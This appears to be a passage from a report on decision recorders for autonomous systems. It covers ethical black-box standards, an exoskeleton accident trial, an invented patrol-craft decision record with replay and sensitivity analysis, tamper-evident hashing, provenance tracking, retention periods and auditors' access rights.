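*Issues Regarding the Future Application of Autonomous Systems to Command and Control* (Pilling, 2015), a research review for Australia's defence department, made an early military proposal. It recommended "blackbox" recording of autonomous decisions and whatever led to them, with a time base that would let investigators work out what had caused what. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed a recorder for robots in general that would continuously store sensor data and the robot's internal state. UWE Bristol's blog post *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* calls for a law requiring every robot to have one.

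*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that work among people. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot. When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest. Each record has a time and a checksum, a short code calculated from the record's contents to detect accidental damage. Most other fields are optional, which is sensible because robots have different sensors. But the field for the robot's decision and its reason is optional too, so a robot could meet the draft standard while recording only what its parts did. Simple event recorders in driverless cars have already had this problem, showing what had gone wrong but not why, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

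Winfield, Webb and colleagues tested a recorder of this kind in Bristol in February 2024 by staging an accident involving a powered frame that helps its wearer lift things (*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, 2024). Volunteers played a warehouse worker, his colleagues and a paramedic. The recorder stored 12 values a second, including the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. Two investigators, who knew only what type of robot to expect, arrived after the accident, interviewed the witnesses and then examined the data.

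The investigators found that two accidents had happened. In the first, Paul's supervisor, Mike, fell during a scuffle and accused Paul of using the exoskeleton to push him. The data showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that Paul hadn't. But the investigators had little confidence in this conclusion, because a fault had kept the recorder from storing the signals from Paul's muscles. One reading a second is also rather slow for catching a shove. Later, when Paul was working alone, a box fell on his face. All the values went to zero at that moment, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power, which was correct because the script included a power cut.

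The team recognised afterwards that a record full of zeros could mean that either the robot or the recorder had failed. In this case there was other evidence, because the paramedic had found the exoskeleton too stiff to move. The team suggested adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry that means the robot is on and working.

The investigators had trouble understanding the data, which came to twelve values a second, or 43,200 an hour. They wanted software that could plot trends or play the data back, as KEEL's toolkit does. They also wished they had looked at the data before the interviews so they could have asked better questions. But they warned that a log can mislead people who start with it, because it is persuasive and records only part of what happened.

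This is encouraging evidence that outsiders can use a recorder, although it comes from two people working for one day. But a power cut isn't a soft decision, and there appears to have been no public trial in which auditors judged a soft decision from its record.

### What to store

A record of a soft decision should start with the raw inputs, each with its time and source. If the patrol craft stores only "closing on the harbour: 50", an auditor can't check whether the boat was approaching. The software may have calculated the 50 from a good radar track or taken it from a setting left over from an exercise. The auditor also needs to check the times. In the draft standard's example, a summary dated 20 April 2022 gives 1 May as the date of the newest record. This is only a mistake in an example, but in a real recorder somebody would have to work out which clock was wrong.

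Each value needs a mark that distinguishes a measured zero from a missing reading, preferably with the reason the reading is missing, such as "radar blocked by rain". Without the mark, nobody can tell whether the craft had measured that a boat was heading out to sea or had no reading of its direction.

The auditor also needs to know which version of the model and its tables the craft was using. Otherwise she can't replay the decision or check whether the navy had approved the software. She also can't replay it if the navy has deleted that version. In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) drew up 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems for CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. The questions include whether developers have kept every earlier version of the algorithms, and whether the system records which training data each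 algorithm depends on.

Thresholds can change during a patrol, so the record should include the ones in force and who had the authority to set them. If a threshold has no name beside it, the auditor can't find out who accepted the trade-off between leaving an approach unwatched and leaving a boat unexamined, or whether that person was entitled to accept it.

The record should include rejected options and their scores, which help show whether the craft had a better choice. A score of 60 for diverting is hard to interpret without knowing whether another option scored 59. The record should also show whether an option scored zero because it lacked support or because an objection blocked it. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether a system records its decisions and actions, but their list of data to record doesn't specifically mention rejected options. This is a serious gap for soft decisions, where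 people often argue about the alternatives.

To judge whether the operator made a real decision, an auditor needs to know what her screen displayed, what she did and how much time she had. An operator who approves a diversion after one second can hardly have considered it. With twenty-four seconds, she could have considered it, though the time alone doesn't prove that she did.

Somebody may also alter the record afterwards. The draft standard's checksum doesn't prevent this, because anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum to match. A cryptographic hash is a stronger kind of checksum, because nobody can feasibly make a different record with the same hash. If each record includes the hash of the one before, a change to an old record breaks the chain. A person who controls the recorder could still rebuild the whole chain, so the craft should regularly send its latest hash to an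 office outside the operators' control. Hashes can't show whether an entry was true when it was recorded, so the sensors should send their readings straight to the recorder, where the decision software can't change them.

### The patrol craft's record

Here is a full record of one diversion, with invented values. The scores use the same formula that stood in for KEEL's.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
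| Time of request | 12 March, 02:14:07, satellite clock |
| Identification signal | None received; receiver passed its self-test at 02:10 |
| Course and speed | Closing on the harbour at 12 knots; radar, 02:14:05 |
| Time approach would be unwatched | 65 minutes; route planner, 02:14:06 |
| Fishing nets | Missing; too dark for the camera |
| Model | Version 3.2, with its fingerprint |
| Arguments for diverting | No signal, 60; closing on the harbour, 50 |
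| Arguments against | Unwatched approach, 25; nets, not applied (30 if seen) |
| Threshold | 50; set by the squadron commander on 1 March, valid until 31 March |
| Options | Divert, 60; send the harbour launch, 0 (blocked, under repair); hold course, the default if nothing reaches 50 |
| Operator's screen | "Divert? Unidentified contact closing on harbour at 12 knots. Nets: can't see." |
| Operator's action | Officer 27 accepted at 02:14:31, after 24 of the 120 seconds allowed |
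| Radio link | Working throughout |
| Craft's action | Turned at 02:14:33 |
| Protection | Fingerprints of this record and the previous one; copies received ashore at 02:14:40 |

While the craft was away, a second boat entered the harbour. Three weeks later, an auditor recalculated the record's fingerprint and compared it with the copy ashore. She then took version 3.2 of the software from the navy's archive, checked its fingerprint too, and entered the recorded inputs. The score was 60, the same as in the record. If it had been 45, she would have suspected that somebody had altered the record, that the craft had run different software, or that the decision had depended on something nobody stored.

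Next she changes the inputs and weights to see what would have reversed the decision.

| Change | Score for diverting | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The boat sends an identification signal | 37.5 | Hold course |
| The camera sees nets | 42 | Hold course |
| The objection counts 40, as the commander wanted | 48 | Hold course |
| The boat closes at 8 knots, which lowers that argument to 30 | 54 | Divert |
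| The approach is unwatched for 80 minutes, which raises the objection to 32 | 54 | Divert |
| Both of the last two changes | 49 | Hold course |

The nets deserve the most attention because the software acted as if there were none when the camera couldn't see, and a clear view of nets would have kept the craft on course. The auditor can now ask why the craft had no night camera, or why the model didn't send it a little closer before deciding. She might not have thought of these questions from the replay alone, because it reproduced the decision perfectly.

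The last row of the table shows that changing only one input at a time can miss combinations that matter. Neither the slower boat nor the longer absence would have reversed the decision alone, but together they would have. With 20 inputs there are 190 pairs, which software can easily test. The auditor should concentrate on changes that could have happened, such as a change in speed within the radar's margin of error.

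### Decisions that pass through several systems

The patrol craft's decision came from one model, but a military recommendation may depend on data that several programs and people have processed. Cunningham et al. point out in *Provenance Narratives and Visualisation to Support Understanding and Trust* that an explanation of such a recommendation has to combine accounts from systems that use different kinds of AI.

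One way to link them is PROV, a standard format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) for recording provenance, the history of how something came about. PROV has three basic elements. An entity is a thing, such as a radar track. An activity uses or produces entities, as when software scores a contact. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. Arrows with fixed meanings, such as "used", "was generated by" and "acted on behalf of", connect these elements.

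An investigator can follow the links back from the diversion to the score, the radar track and the radar's calibration file. If engineers discover that the calibration was wrong for a week in March, she can also follow the links forward from the faulty file to every decision that relied on it.

*Managing Provenance using Multimedia Narrative* (2018) applies this to uncrewed vehicles. While a drone was shadowing a suspected hostile platform, the system reassigned another vehicle, without human direction, to relay the drone's communications. When a user asked why, the software used the PROV records to trace the events that led to the change and turned them into a narrative. This was preliminary work on a single example, so it doesn't show whether commanders would find the narratives useful.

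PROV records show what a decision depended on, but not necessarily how much each item mattered. *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020) extends SHOP3, an automated planner, to record the dependencies in its plans, so that a reviewer can test how changed assumptions would affect the support for a plan and the confidence it deserves. A commander who has stopped trusting one source could use this to see how much of a plan is still supported.

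*Ignite & Oxford launch AI tool for AV safety compliance* (Tarre, 2026) reports on a tool that checks a vehicle's behaviour against traffic laws and keeps a record for engineers and regulators. The project, announced in May 2026, is a collaboration between Ignite by FORVIA HELLA, a car-industry firm, and Oxford Semantic Technologies, a Samsung-owned software company. The tool uses RDFox, a database that stores knowledge as a graph of linked facts, such as "car 7 is approaching crossing 12". The companies translate traffic laws into rules that the software can apply to those facts.

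Oxford Semantic Technologies' chief executive claims that "we can see exactly why a vehicle acts in a certain way", which would be true if the rules chose the action. But if a neural network drives and the rules only check its driving, the record shows that stopping at the crossing was legal but doesn't show why the car stopped. The car might have mistaken a shadow for a pedestrian. A regulator would still find the legal check useful, and a navy could check diversions against standing orders in the same way. Somebody has to turn vague laws into exact rules, for example by deciding what speed is too fast for a wet road. The companies hope to use the records as evidence for European approval, but Tarre reports no trial results.

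### Records that are hard to keep or replay

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) suggests that recording the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator find out exactly why it went wrong. This is plausible if the robot reasons with an explicit model. But a large neural network's internal state may consist of billions of numbers that a reader can't interpret, so storing them could help investigators replay the decision but wouldn't explain it.

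Replay is also less certain if a model's output varies between runs. For a language model, the navy can store the report, the full instructions, the settings and the random numbers used to choose words. Even then, small differences in how computers round numbers can change one word and then everything after it. If a company runs the model on its own servers and later withdraws it, the navy can't replay the model's decisions at all. The record therefore has to include the original answer. An auditor who still has the model can run it 50 times to see how typical that answer was. If it diverts in 46 runs, the decision was normal for that model. If it diverts in only 3, probably either chance played a large part or the record is missing something that affected the decision.

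A model that keeps learning at sea may change overnight. If it takes up 10 gigabytes and the navy saves a nightly copy from each of 500 craft, the copies will take up about 1.8 million gigabytes a year. It would be simpler to freeze the model during a patrol and update it in port, so that all the craft share a few archived versions. An auditor would then know which version she was checking, though the craft would adapt more slowly to smugglers' new tactics.

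Video takes up far more space than decision records. A camera that produces 5 megabits a second fills 54 gigabytes a day, so a one-terabyte drive that overwrites its oldest data holds only about the last 18 days, and an auditor who arrived after three weeks would find the video gone. If the craft instead keeps ten minutes of video on either side of each decision and makes four decisions a night, it needs 3 gigabytes a night and the drive can hold 11 months of video. But this would leave no video of a boat that the software never detected, so the craft should also keep video from some randomly chosen periods.

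How long to keep records depends on who may need them. The EU's AI Act generally requires records from high-risk systems to be kept for six months. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether the armed forces keep logs until the time limit for prosecuting any possible crime has passed. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, puts no time limit on prosecuting war crimes, so records of weapons decisions may need to be kept forever. The written record of a decision is small enough to keep that long, even if the video isn't.

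If the radio link fails, the craft and the control room will each have only part of the record. The craft must log when it asked for approval, when it lost the link and which rule allowed it to proceed. Otherwise an auditor can't distinguish an operator who ignored a request from one who never received it. The craft's clock must also match the control room's. The operator approved the diversion at 02:14:31, and the craft turned two seconds later. If the craft's clock had been 40 seconds slow, its log would have shown the turn at 02:13:53, 38 seconds before the approval.

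Classified data limit who can read a record, but a navy can still prove later that nobody has changed it. It could compute a cryptographic fingerprint (a hash) of each entry and publish the fingerprints while keeping the entries secret. If it releases an entry years later, anyone can check it against the published fingerprint. An entry containing only a threshold from 0 to 100 would be easy to guess, because an outsider could compute the fingerprints of all 101 whole numbers and see which one matched. To prevent this, the navy would need to add a long random number to each entry before computing the fingerprint, and keep that number secret until it releases the entry.

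### Who may audit, and with what access

IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering body IEEE, sets transparency requirements according to what different groups of people need. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft version in *IEEE P7001*. The draft names five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group, an assessor gives the system a level from 0 to 5 by checking whether it demonstrably has the required property. Level 1 covers what a well-designed system might already have offered at the time, while some higher levels depended on unfinished research.

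Separate levels help a buyer because a supplier can't use an excellent operator's display to claim that its system is ready for accident investigators. The standard also requires information to be honest and relevant to the causes of a decision, so a language model's unfaithful justification shouldn't count. But the levels measure only what people can find out about a system, so a craft could get a 5 for investigators and still make bad decisions.

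Access should match the auditor's task. For safety certifiers, the draft starts with documents describing the system and how its maker tested it. Higher levels of access may include the source code and everything needed to repeat the tests. An accident investigator needs a record of the events leading up to the accident and, ideally, details of the system's internal decision-making. For the patrol craft, this means the full record, the archived model and a computer to run it on. A squadron's own reviewer could work with less for routine checks, but should be able to get the rest if something looks wrong.

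A navy should settle these rights before it buys the system. The IEEE Standards Association notes that the makers of driverless cars often shared their recorders' data voluntarily, but an investigator can't rely on goodwill after a death. Stumborg and colleagues designed their questions so that a buyer could turn each one into a contract requirement. For example, "Does the IAS [intelligent autonomous system] record all commands it receives?" becomes a requirement to record them. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020), the report of a 2019 workshop in Canberra, similarly proposes that contractors on larger, riskier projects write a formal plan for legal and ethical assurance. The report is not official Australian policy.

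The CNA questions are weaker on independence. One is whether the navy has documented and publicised the independence of its oversight bodies, and another is whether it has mitigated or waived every conflict of interest. A navy could answer yes to both after waiving every conflict it found. Other questions are more demanding: whether people who report concerns about a log are safe from retaliation, and whether the person in charge of the logs records every request for access, including those refused. A list of refusals would help a court or parliament see whether the navy was keeping auditors away from its worst cases.

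A stricter test of independence would cover who chooses the decisions to examine, who pays the auditor and who can stop her from publishing. OpenAI set the dates that its outside investigators could examine, and an auditor who can look only at decisions the navy selects is limited in the same way. She should also be able to run the replay herself, without the operator or the supplier. The navy can make this possible by depositing each version of the model with her office before the craft sails.

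Military secrecy will keep most of these records from the people a decision harms. If the craft rammed a fishing boat, the boat's owner couldn't expect to see the model's weights. But an inspector with security clearance could replay the decision and tell the owner whether the craft had followed its orders and what would have changed the result. European courts and data protection authorities can already examine a credit agency's secrets in a similar way on a borrower's behalf. The inspector would have to be outside the chain of command, and the American memorandum of June 2026 doesn't provide for one.
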